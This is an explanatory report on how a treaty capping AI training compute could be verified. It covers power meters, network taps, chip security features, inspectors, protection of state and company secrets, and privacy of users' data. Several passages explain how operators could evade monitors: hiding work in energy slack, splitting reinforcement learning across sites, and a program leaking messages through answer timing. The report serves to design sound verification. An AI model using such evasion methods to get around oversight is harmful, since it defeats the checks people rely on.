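A data centre's power use is only a rough guide to how much computing it does, because the energy needed for one operation varies widely. Kimpson and colleagues found that a 16-bit operation on an NVIDIA A100 took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. Multiplying by zero, for example, takes less energy. An operator could therefore do its declared work with little energy, let the verifier assume that it took more, and use the difference for hidden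 work. At 8-bit precision, hidden operations would take as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the site's capacity, leaving 58% of the time free. The A100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the site's full 16-bit capacity. This is an upper limit, because one operator might not be able to combine every method of hiding work. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed hid 41% of capacity.

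Power metering becomes far more useful when the verifier can repeat the declared work and measure the energy it takes. With this and every other restriction Kimpson and colleagues considered, the hidden share fell to at most 5.9%. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s, up to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP could remain hidden over 90 days. Metering would then be good enough for a treaty that banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, but not for MIRI's limit of 10^24.

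### Inspecting code and models

Once the verifier has confirmed the records, a person or a program still has to check the code, data and model against the treaty's rules. A program in the trusted cluster could do this and report only the result. Human inspectors could notice things the program wasn't written to look for, but they would see the company's most valuable secrets.

Researchers disagree about how closely a verifier needs to look. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on limits on training compute. They would prefer rules based on a model's safety, but think that researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that compute totals give too little information to check other rules that states might want, such as a ban on using an approved model for fraud. The system it proposes would capture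 enough evidence to identify every calculation that a model performs. Amodo lists two narrower claims that its tools might check: that training follows agreed code and data, and that the model in use has passed certain tests.

States that want only a cap on training therefore have good reason to reject the more intrusive systems. Equipment that can identify every use of every model would let them add rules later without new hardware, but it would also collect far more information than they need to verify a cap.

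### When training looks like inference

Many methods depend on telling training from inference, and reinforcement learning makes that harder. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, even though its purpose is training.

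This inference can take up most of the computation. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, generation takes 20 operations for every six spent on training, or 77% of the total. Generation also uses chips less efficiently, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If they reach 10% of peak speed during generation and 40% during training, generation will take up 93% of their time.

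A verifier watching such a site would see mostly inference. The developer could generate the attempts in one data centre and adjust the weights in another. The attempts are ordinary text, so they would look much like answers to customers. Rerunning a sample of the first site's work would confirm only that the site had truthfully reported inference. To find out what the inference was for, the verifier would have to trace the text to the second site, for instance by checking where that site's training data came from.

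Kimpson and colleagues designed their facility meter to detect training in which all the chips work in step, so it might miss reinforcement learning spread over separate groups of chips. Sensors on individual chips could be better at detecting it. Kimpson detected bursts of training as short as five seconds among ordinary inference, but neither he nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested reinforcement learning.

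The treaty would have to specify which operations count towards its computation limit. For example, a developer might use 10^25 FLOP to have a model generate attempts at tasks, and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to adjust its weights based on the results. This would comply with a limit of 10^25 FLOP if only the adjustments counted, but break it if everything did. Counting everything is safer, because a developer could otherwise improve a model substantially by using far more computation to generate attempts. But the verifier would then have to know whether the model was generating output for training, as well as how much computation this used.

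States could avoid part of the problem by requiring operators to declare all their work. The verifier would then check whether the chips were doing the declared work, as Kimpson's monitor does, without having to decide whether an unfamiliar pattern was training.

### How ready the technology is

Baker and colleagues group the technical methods into three "layers", each of which could eventually check compliance on its own. The table compares them.

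| Layer | What it could establish | Can existing chips use it? | Main unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | which code, data and models the chip used | partly; insecure chips may need replacing | trusting suppliers; checking that a chip matches its design; recognising disguised code |
| Network taps | whether the data exchanged between chips matches the declared work | yes, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip | proving from the traffic that nothing else ran; building taps that both sides trust |
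| Analog sensors, such as power meters, with repetition of sampled work | whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for the site's total | yes, with new sensors and trusted clusters | detecting records designed to pass; predicting how much power a job should use; preventing tampering |

Security features in the chip could eventually be the least error-prone option, but taps and sensors are better suited to the millions of chips already in use. Using several layers would help because a violator would have to defeat all of them. But taps and sensors may both rely on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a fault there could undermine both.

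Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they still expect violators to get around all three layers until research advances. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues give a more optimistic estimate of a few years. The two views are compatible because the estimate assumes that states first make a serious effort to develop the technology. One of Harack and colleagues' schemes has only two main requirements: simple monitoring devices in each data centre, and a separate data centre that serves as a trusted cluster.

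*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a much more ambitious target of installation within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. The 2026 experiments don't yet support that schedule. They tested sensors on single chips and simulated the facility meter and the network gateway, but none monitored a real data centre whose operator was trying to cheat.

In November 2026, Shih and colleagues described three complementary approaches to verification that the United States and China could develop together: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, inspectors' visits would belong to the first, repeating committed records to the second, and taps or chip features to the third. The two countries could begin with whichever mechanisms are most mature.

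### Using inspectors in the meantime

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both scheduled and surprise inspections of data centres as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. More thorough inspections, which would add destructive tests on sample chips and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

Inspectors would be most useful if states had agreed to a halt. They could confirm that chips were disconnected, seal the equipment and return unannounced to check the seals. If the site had to keep serving customers, inspectors could remove the fast cables between groups of chips. The operator could still train models, but only with the less efficient methods developed for slow connections.

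A cap on training runs is harder to inspect in person. An operator could stop a forbidden run when inspectors arrived at the gate and switch the chips to answering customers' requests before the inspectors reached the machines. Inspectors would therefore also need something that keeps recording between visits, such as a sealed power meter. They could also copy the site's job schedules and ask staff to explain any gaps.

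States could instead post inspectors permanently at the largest sites. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes more than eight full-time staff, so 100 sites would need about 850. That would be a large organisation, but it would cost little compared with the data centres. The inspectors could also guard the meters and taps and watch operators make the recordings that Kimpson's method needs.

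*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons from nuclear treaties, recommends this kind of early start, in which states first build an incomplete system with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if they later decide to. It also calls for secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private information, since inspectors who can enter a building still need to find out what its machines have been doing.

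## Protecting state and company secrets during inspection

An inspector who can find out what a data centre has been computing will usually also learn other things, such as how its owner trains models or how much work the centre does for the armed forces. Arms-control specialists call this collateral information. The risk of revealing it gives even a state that complies with the treaty a reason to keep inspectors out.

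### Why agreements fail when both sides want them

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the problem with a model of two states, one of which might build weapons while the other watches. They argue as follows:

1. Weapons are expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016), so two rivals would both gain from a deal that saved the money and left their relative strength unchanged.
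2. Either might cheat in secret, so the deal lasts only if the other side would probably notice.
3. Satellites and spies sometimes see enough. If they don't, the state has to let inspectors in.
4. Inspectors with enough access could detect any violation, but they would also see weaknesses that their own government could exploit.
5. If they saw too much, that government would do better to attack, or to build weapons itself, than to keep the deal.
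6. Access therefore has a minimum, below which cheating pays, and a maximum, above which the inspected state is unsafe. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal can work.

The minimum comes from weighing what a cheat could gain and lose. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, a state will keep its word if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before anyone can respond, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance, which a cheat loses if discovered. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, τ must be at least 63%. If G were 45, τ would need to be at least 75%. The monitor would have to watch very closely any state that believed a secret AI project could quickly give it a decisive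 lead.

Without the fourth step, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting the weapon. But the model assumes that inspections can reach certainty, cost nothing and never lead to a false accusation against a state. Today's methods for checking data centres meet none of these conditions, so an AI treaty could fail for lack of good inspection methods even if nobody had secrets to protect. The model also allows only one side to arm, though Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can.

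In Iraq, the trade-off contributed to a war. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons. Baker and colleagues note that an AI treaty could make refusal to cooperate a procedural breach in itself. Given what happened in Iraq, that looks wiser than presuming that anyone who refuses is hiding a forbidden training run.

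In the 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed to other countries that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count.

Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases, from Iraq, the Cold War and the years between the world wars, account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That is good evidence that the trade-off is common, but weaker evidence that it decided each outcome. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman herself argues that social unrest or a change of leader can make rivals readier to sign agreements, sometimes with intensive verification.

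### Where AI data centres fall

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the armed forces and industry use the technology. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs. Nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so an inspector who tours one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

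When a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, only close inspection can verify limits on it, and close inspection exposes a great deal of sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They place drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology in it, and found almost no arms-control agreements covering them. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system.

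Satellites took on many new military and commercial roles in the 1970s, which made space technology hard to inspect without exposing secrets. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an unacceptable risk by disclosing information.

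In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for long-range missiles and for space flight. The United States wanted to inspect both, and talks on a freeze collapsed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and space rockets had grown larger, and the two countries agreed to limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the visible difference between missiles and space rockets. If the second explanation is even partly right, states could make AI easier to verify by putting training, public services and military work in separate buildings.

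Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to fail. Their forecast is mainly about military software, whose purpose an inspector could discover only by examining its inner workings. A cap on training compute, by contrast, applies equally to a chatbot and a targeting system, so the verifier needs to know how much calculation went into a model but not what the model is for. Vaynman and Volpe also left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so they didn't test limits on chips.

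A compute cap therefore makes violations easier to detect, but it does little to limit what inspectors learn, because one cluster may serve paying customers, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency in the same week. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability, with states competing over compute, factories, talent and energy. States can count chips, so the objection is stronger as a doubt about whether they would want a limit at all, which no inspection system can settle.

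### What a monitor could learn by accident

The next table lists the main secrets at risk. Several come from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on lessons from arms control for designers of AI verification.

| Secret | How a check could expose it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | someone copies them from a network tap or a saved training record | run the model at once without paying to train it |
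| Training methods | inspectors read the code in order to repeat part of the work | use the methods in its own models |
| Military and intelligence work | records show which programs ran and when | learn how far the armed forces depend on AI, and for what |
| Bottlenecks | chip counts, wiring plans and records of breakdowns | find the part whose loss would stop the site |
| Speed of mobilisation | records show chips moving from commercial to state work | estimate how fast the state could react in a crisis |
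| Rhythm of experiments | compliance reports arrive at revealing times | predict when the next model will appear |

A company cannot take back leaked weights or methods, but a state can limit the damage from leaked details of its power supply by moving a vulnerable line or buying spare transformers.

Bottlenecks and mobilisation speed are harder to protect because they overlap with what the verifier needs to know. To confirm that a site could not have completed a forbidden run, someone has to know how many chips it has, how fast they can exchange data and how often they are in use. Those facts would also help a saboteur or a military planner.

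### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A jointly governed office would compare reports of chip use with lists of chips, and could ask for access if the evidence suggested a breach. He argues that such a system needs "filterability". Technical means and institutional rules should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, because an inspector's promise to ignore what he sees would not be enough. The inspected party should also be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on.

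Even yes-or-no answers can reveal sensitive details. If a verifier may ask whether a training run exceeded any figure it chooses, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance. It should also fix the timetable, because a company that sends a certificate whenever it finishes a run reveals the pace of its research. A weekly certificate covering everything the site did reveals much less.

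Daley warns that a state has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data with future AI systems, as well as what it can infer now. Years of routine reports, combined with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, might reveal when a laboratory starts its large projects. The treaty could require the monitor to delete old data, but nobody can prove that a rival has destroyed its last copy. Deleting everything would also prevent the monitor from re-examining an old case when new evidence appears.

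The operator is safer keeping the records and giving the verifier only their hashes. But someone who can guess a record's contents can hash the guess and see whether it matches. If a record shows only which of twenty known programs ran, twenty guesses are enough. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until the verifier selects the record.

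Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that an entire system could withstand a hostile state. He also describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears leaks releases less data, which leaves its rival in doubt and leads it to demand more access. Better analysis can make both sides more anxious, because the software that finds a hidden training run also finds other secrets.

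### Protective measures and their limits

Giving the verifier only a yes or no limits what it can learn, but both sides must trust the program that produces the answer. A dishonest program could pass a hidden message by delaying some answers and not others. To prevent this, each side can read the program beforehand and require it to answer at fixed times. A "no" could result from a violation or a faulty cable, and finding out which usually requires the verifier to see more information.

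Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The host fears a hidden transmitter, and the verifier fears a hidden switch that makes every result show compliance. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that both sides have vetted. One way to vet them is to build many identical devices and let each side choose some at random to take apart before the rest go into service. Sabotaging the whole batch would then risk discovery. This check can't detect later tampering, so neither side can be allowed to access the installed devices alone.

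A trusted cluster would limit the problem of protecting secrets to one room that both sides guard, but they would have to agree where to put it. *Verification for International AI Governance* discusses putting it in a neutral place, which would reassure the verifier but require a company to send its most valuable files abroad. If the cluster stayed in the company's own country, the verifier would worry more about tampering. In both cases a break-in could be disastrous, since records from several companies might pass through the same room.

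An essay from the Institute for Progress proposes that data never leave the chip's enclosure. A second processor beside each AI chip would check the work and sign a statement about it, for example that a model had passed a safety test. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and disable the chip. The essay estimates that building a prototype ready for industry to develop could take three years and about $30 million. Chips already in use would still lack the device, and owners would have to accept hardware that can switch itself off.

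Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace much of this trust, but the Institute for Progress essay calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI and says they are hard to secure without trustworthy hardware. A proof also covers only the calculation that someone submits, so it can't show what happens in a second data centre.

### What the verifier receives in one case

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP and requires every large model to pass a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP at a declared site. A trusted cluster holds the sensitive records and checks compliance.

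| What the verifier must establish | What it receives | What it never sees |
|---|---|---|
| The training records are true | hashes of all the records, then "match" or "no match" for a random sample | code, training data, weights |
| The run stayed under the cap | "below 10^25" | the figure of 8 × 10^24 and the model's design |
| The site did no other large run | "accounted for" | detailed power readings and customers' jobs |
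| The model passed the test | "pass" | the model's answers |
| The public is using the model that passed | "same model" | weights and conversations |

The company would not see the test questions beforehand either, because it could then train the model to pass them. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists this combination of open equipment and secret test content as a best practice.

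The verifier still learns some collateral information. It knows how many chips the site has and that the company has finished a model large enough to need the test, and it can probably work out roughly when. If the cluster returned "no match", the company would have to explain the result, following a procedure that should already be set out in the treaty. For example, the cluster might rerun the same record and then take a larger sample before the company admits one or two inspectors approved by both sides.

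### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for admitting inspectors while protecting secrets. When one member demands a challenge inspection in another's territory, "managed access" rules let the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict laboratory analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion some other way.

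Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, so the main worry was commercial. With AI, inspections could expose both commercial and military secrets.

The comparison with chemical weapons inspections fails when it comes to laboratory testing. A test for nerve agent gives a definite answer without revealing what else is in the sample. AI inspectors have no equivalent substance to test for, because permitted and forbidden training runs use the same arithmetic. An AI inspector who let the host log off every computer would lose most of the evidence, though she could still count chips and trace cables. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for challenge inspections also has not had a full trial, because no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

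### Nuclear material

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, requires the agency to request only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors can examine especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises without taking them away. Only agency staff who need confidential information for their work may have it, and a state can object to individual inspectors.

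West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also thought an attack would be less likely if Moscow could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. A country accused of a secret AI project might welcome inspectors for the same reason.

But nuclear secrets are harder to exploit than AI secrets. A rival that learned how a German enrichment plant worked would still need years to build one, whereas stolen weights run on any suitable chips the same day. Records of computation also need much more elaborate checks than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and measure. And confidentiality rules don't stop people who are willing to break them. Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral monitor could in principle remove the trade-off, but a state would have to believe that the monitor would report a violation and that no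 spy agency had infiltrated it, as the CIA had in Iraq.

### Missiles and warheads

Nuclear weapons inspectors have used instruments that check one narrow fact. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. For one missile factory, the United States also devised a sensor to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. American negotiators had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories.

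Warheads are more sensitive than missiles because a full radiation measurement could reveal their design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on "information barriers", which put the detector and a simple computer in a sealed box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or red light.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine without measuring its secret design. Inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and through the one they want to check, with a bank of detectors behind each. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the complement of the expected result. If a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at some point, the owner loads 700, so that the total is about 1,000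 there and at every other point. A matching warhead therefore gives a uniform reading that contains no design information, while a fake produces visible differences. The inspectors decide at random which bank goes behind which warhead, so an owner who loaded one bank dishonestly would risk being caught.

Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, because no physical measurement can detect whether a system will do harm. This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits what models can do, but a much weaker one to a treaty that limits chips or energy. A developer can also alter a model minutes after a test, whereas a warhead in a sealed container stays the same until the next visit. Comparing hashes would reveal any change to the model, but a verifier would have to keep comparing them for as long as the model was in service.

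### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit suspicious sites. The visits would give the Americans some reassurance, but Khrushchev feared they would also give them a chance to spy. The talks failed to produce a complete ban.

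Daley argues that each number came from a government's political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not from seismology. American opponents of a ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it depended on favourable rock and on building the cavity unnoticed, difficulties that supporters stressed. A compute limit would raise the same dispute. Checking more of a site's records raises the chance of finding a false one, but no formula can determine what chance is good enough for a government.

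A yearly quota is a poor model for data centres, though, because it suits rare events that instruments can detect from far away, and a training run produces no shock wave. Inspectors can also find traces of a nuclear test afterwards, but discovering a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the model is too late to prevent anything. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenges. He also recommends that the two sides test equipment together before they negotiate, as an international Group of Scientific Experts did for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though AI negotiators would need to work much faster.

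### Military data centres

The trade-off is most severe where the armed forces own the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. It expects only limited success in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of serious effort.

An exemption for military sites would leave a large gap. A single base with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed could complete twelve runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year. Exempting all military work, even off base, would be worse, because a company could call any forbidden run a defence contract. But generals on both sides will probably oppose a treaty that covers bases.

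A treaty can protect secrets by leaving some sites unmonitored. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran placed reactors and centrifuge plants under thorough monitoring but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend the omission because perfect transparency might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to accept. The omission was tolerable because the explosives were useless without enriched uranium, which Iran made in the monitored plants. An AI treaty could leave military bases unmonitored only if it controlled the supply of chips before they reached the army, because a base that has its own chips needs nothing more from outside to train a model.

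States could therefore let each military have a fixed number of chips and keep their use secret. The IAEA's standard agreement has a similar provision for nuclear material in permitted military uses, such as submarine fuel. The state tells the agency how much material it has withdrawn from safeguards, but does not have to disclose classified details of the activity. In a year, 800 H100-equivalents could complete about one training run of 10^25 FLOP, and 80 could complete about one of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Modern armed forces will probably want far more chips than either number.

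A larger allowance would need restrictions on how the chips connect. The host could switch off its machines and cover the screens, as hosts may do under managed access at a chemical plant, while inspectors checked that no fast cables connected the groups of chips. The groups could still run finished models, but large training runs would be less efficient. Inspectors would have to return at short notice.

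The most ambitious compromise would put military sites under the same sealed system as commercial ones, with only a verdict leaving the base. This would close the gap, but an army would have to install equipment that its main rival helped design. States could start with commercial sites and extend the system to bases after several years without a leak. *Verification for International AI Governance* also advises keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible. A government that expects to sign a treaty could follow this advice now by building its next large data centre outside military bases.

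## The data of people who use monitored data centres

Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast may use a laptop that no treaty would cover, but the model that answers probably runs in a data centre that inspectors would monitor. Hospitals also send scans to these data centres, and law firms send their clients' contracts. Exempting home computers protects only what people do on their own machines. The privacy of data they send to a data centre depends on what a verifier could see there and on how much the AI companies already see.

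### What companies already keep

King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six American AI developers and found that all six appear to train their models on users' chats. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that every provider studied allows people to read consumers' conversations for safety, quality, abuse enforcement or support. With at least two providers, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows a conversation to be used for training even if the user had opted out. Anthropic used to delete consumer chats after 30 days. Since August 2025, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup*, it has kept them for five years unless the user opts out of training. This evidence is mostly about what companies allow themselves to do, and it doesn't show how often anyone reads a chat.

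In at least one case, OpenAI staff discussed a user's chats in some detail. Months before a gunman killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had found his conversations and banned his account. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* retells the case and concludes that people already live with companies monitoring their chats and reporting them to the government. The case supports the claim about monitoring but not the claim about reporting.

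Business customers can get more privacy. In August 2026 OpenAI announced "Zero Data Retention" for eligible customers who connect their own software to its models. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in “Zero Data Retention” for its AI* (2026) quotes the company's promise to keep neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. Anthropic, by contrast, has since June 2026 required businesses using its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It plans to let companies with a no-retention policy store the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers instead.

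A treaty that required conversations to be stored for checking would change little for most consumers, except that a foreign government would have a say in what happened to their data. It would be a much bigger change for a business that now pays to have its conversations deleted.

### Three levels of access

A verifier's access to customers' data can range from a power reading to a full transcript. The next table divides this access into three levels.

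| Level of access | What the verifier receives | What it reveals about a customer | Rules it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals and physical signals | chip counts, power readings, traffic volumes | very little, if many customers share the site | a halt; a rough check on a training cap |
| Sealed records | hashes, then a verdict on a random sample | nothing directly, if the equipment works | a training cap; a rule that the model in use has passed its tests |
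| Readable content | requests, answers, training data | whatever the customer wrote or uploaded | rules on what people may use a model for |

Verifying a cap on training runs doesn't require anyone to read customers' conversations, but it can still involve processing them. If the cap is high, power readings may be enough to confirm that a data centre is running the inference it declared. With a low cap, the verifier would want to rerun a sample of that inference in a trusted cluster, and the sample would contain customers' requests.

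Verifying rules on deployment can require more access to users' data. Baker and colleagues say a verifier must check a model's outputs as well as the model itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme that is meant to support even bans on particular uses of an approved model. Sealed records can show which model answered a request, but a program or a person has to read the request to find out whether someone used the model for fraud.

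A program that releases only a verdict would still make mistakes. If it checked a billion conversations a day for signs of a banned use and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would flag a million innocent conversations every day. Someone would have to read at least some of the flagged conversations to find the real violations, so a ban on particular uses tends to lead to people reading content. A training cap would require that only in rare cases, such as when a sample failed for no obvious reason.

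MIRI's draft treaty is mainly about training. A note to its article on chip use, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that inspectors should receive only the information they need, without sensitive user data or military secrets. But one method in the same article is to rerun declared work at the treaty agency's own facility. If that work included inference, customers' requests would have to leave the data centre, which would require more trust in the agency than using a jointly guarded cluster on the operator's site. Operators can't decline to be checked, because the article requires them to switch off the chips where inspectors can't get enough assurance.

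### How many conversations a sample would contain

The number of conversations that enter a trusted cluster depends heavily on how the operator divides its records. A server with eight H100s running a 100-billion-parameter model at 10% of peak speed processes about 14 million tokens an hour, or roughly 7,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. If each record covers an hour of one server's work, a sample of 300 records contains about two million conversations.

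If each record is a single conversation, the same sample contains 300 conversations. Small records work just as well for the verifier, provided it weights the draw by how much computing each record represents. The operator would need to produce many more hashes, but each hash takes up very little space.

Data centres process many customers' requests together, and the mix can slightly change each answer. Repeating one conversation exactly may therefore require the others processed with it, unless the operator uses software that stops the mix from affecting answers. Such software would keep other customers' conversations out of the sample.

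### Keeping records or deleting them

A verifier can repeat an inference only if someone keeps the original request until the check is over, but strict privacy requires the company to delete it at once. Keeping a hash instead doesn't resolve the conflict, because once the conversation is deleted, the hash proves only that some record existed.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* prioritises checking and would have the operator keep the readable evidence, including customer data, "for as long as needed". Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would also require the operator to hold a large archive of conversations, which thieves could steal and courts or police could demand.

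There are at least three ways to keep less:

- **Draw the sample quickly.** The operator could hand over its hashes every hour, wait for the verifier's random choice and delete everything else. On the assumptions above, a site with 10,000 H100s serving only customers would handle about 19 billion conversations in 90 days. If the verifier drew 300 of them, the chance that it would pick any particular one is about one in 60 million. But the verifier could not return to old records when new evidence appeared.
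- **Leave the records with the customer.** This resembles what Anthropic plans for some businesses. A hospital would keep its own files and bring them to the trusted cluster if the verifier chose one. The operator would then depend on thousands of customers to keep their files intact, and one careless customer could make it look like a cheat.
- **Exempt some of the chips.** The operator could run private services on separate machines without keeping records, and the verifier would rely on power readings and limits on the connections between chips. Those machines would be an obvious place to hide forbidden work.

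Requests to delete data raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the treaty treats every missing record as a failure, a company that honours a user's request to erase a chat could fail an inspection. The treaty could allow a few gaps, but a dishonest operator would exploit them. Suppose it allowed 5% of the computing at a site with 10,000 H100s to go unrecorded. Over 90 days at 40% of peak speed, the unrecorded share would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a cap of 10^25 FLOP but above the 10^24 FLOP ban in MIRI's treaty. A low cap therefore leaves less room for deleted records, so users lose some privacy even if they never train anything.

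### Zero data retention in Plan A

Alexander says that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for joint American and Chinese regulation, calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AIs. The scenario's own supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, is more restrictive. It divides uses of AI into tiers:

- **Lower risk:** most consumer and business use, including medicine and law, may run without data retention, though the models would still refuse some requests and screen for misuse. However, only models behind the frontier may run with "true" zero data retention.
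- **High risk:** companies must log everything an AI does when it helps with dangerous research, such as work relevant to engineered pandemics, or with building robots and chip-making equipment.
- **Extreme risk:** AIs that do AI research run inside separate research data centres, under closer controls.

Guards would carry all the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk ones, to the research data centres so that safety researchers could use them. A customer who used the best available model for ordinary work might therefore have their conversations stored and possibly studied.

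A critic's essay, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, gives the plan's worldwide limits as 100,000 H100-equivalents with no retention, 100 million with "probabilistic" zero retention, and 100 billion with neither protection. "Probabilistic" presumably means that companies keep a random share of conversations. The fully private part would be about a millionth of the total.

The private allowance would be more useful than that fraction suggests. At 10% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s running a model with 100 billion parameters could process about 4,000 tokens a day for each of a billion people. That is enough for an ordinary chat, but far too little for AI agents that work on a company's files for hours. One reason for a limit is that 100,000 unmonitored H100s could complete a frontier training run within a year. One of Plan A's authors replied to the critic that the plan would still work with a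 much larger share of private inference, so the precise limits don't seem essential to it. Whether governments would keep any promise to delete data is a separate dispute.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

A verifier also wants to know who is using the chips, because a developer could rent computing power instead of owning it. "Know your customer" rules already require banks to identify their customers, and several proposals would extend this requirement to companies that rent out AI chips.

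*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers already have most of the information they would need. A provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips they rent and for how long. It can also usually tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and estimate how much computing it used, without opening the customer's files. The paper's case study is Executive Order 14110, which directed the US Commerce Department to write rules under which American providers would report foreign customers who trained very large models. The default threshold was 10^26 FLOP. A customer with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach that, so almost nobody would have been reported. The rules never took effect, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

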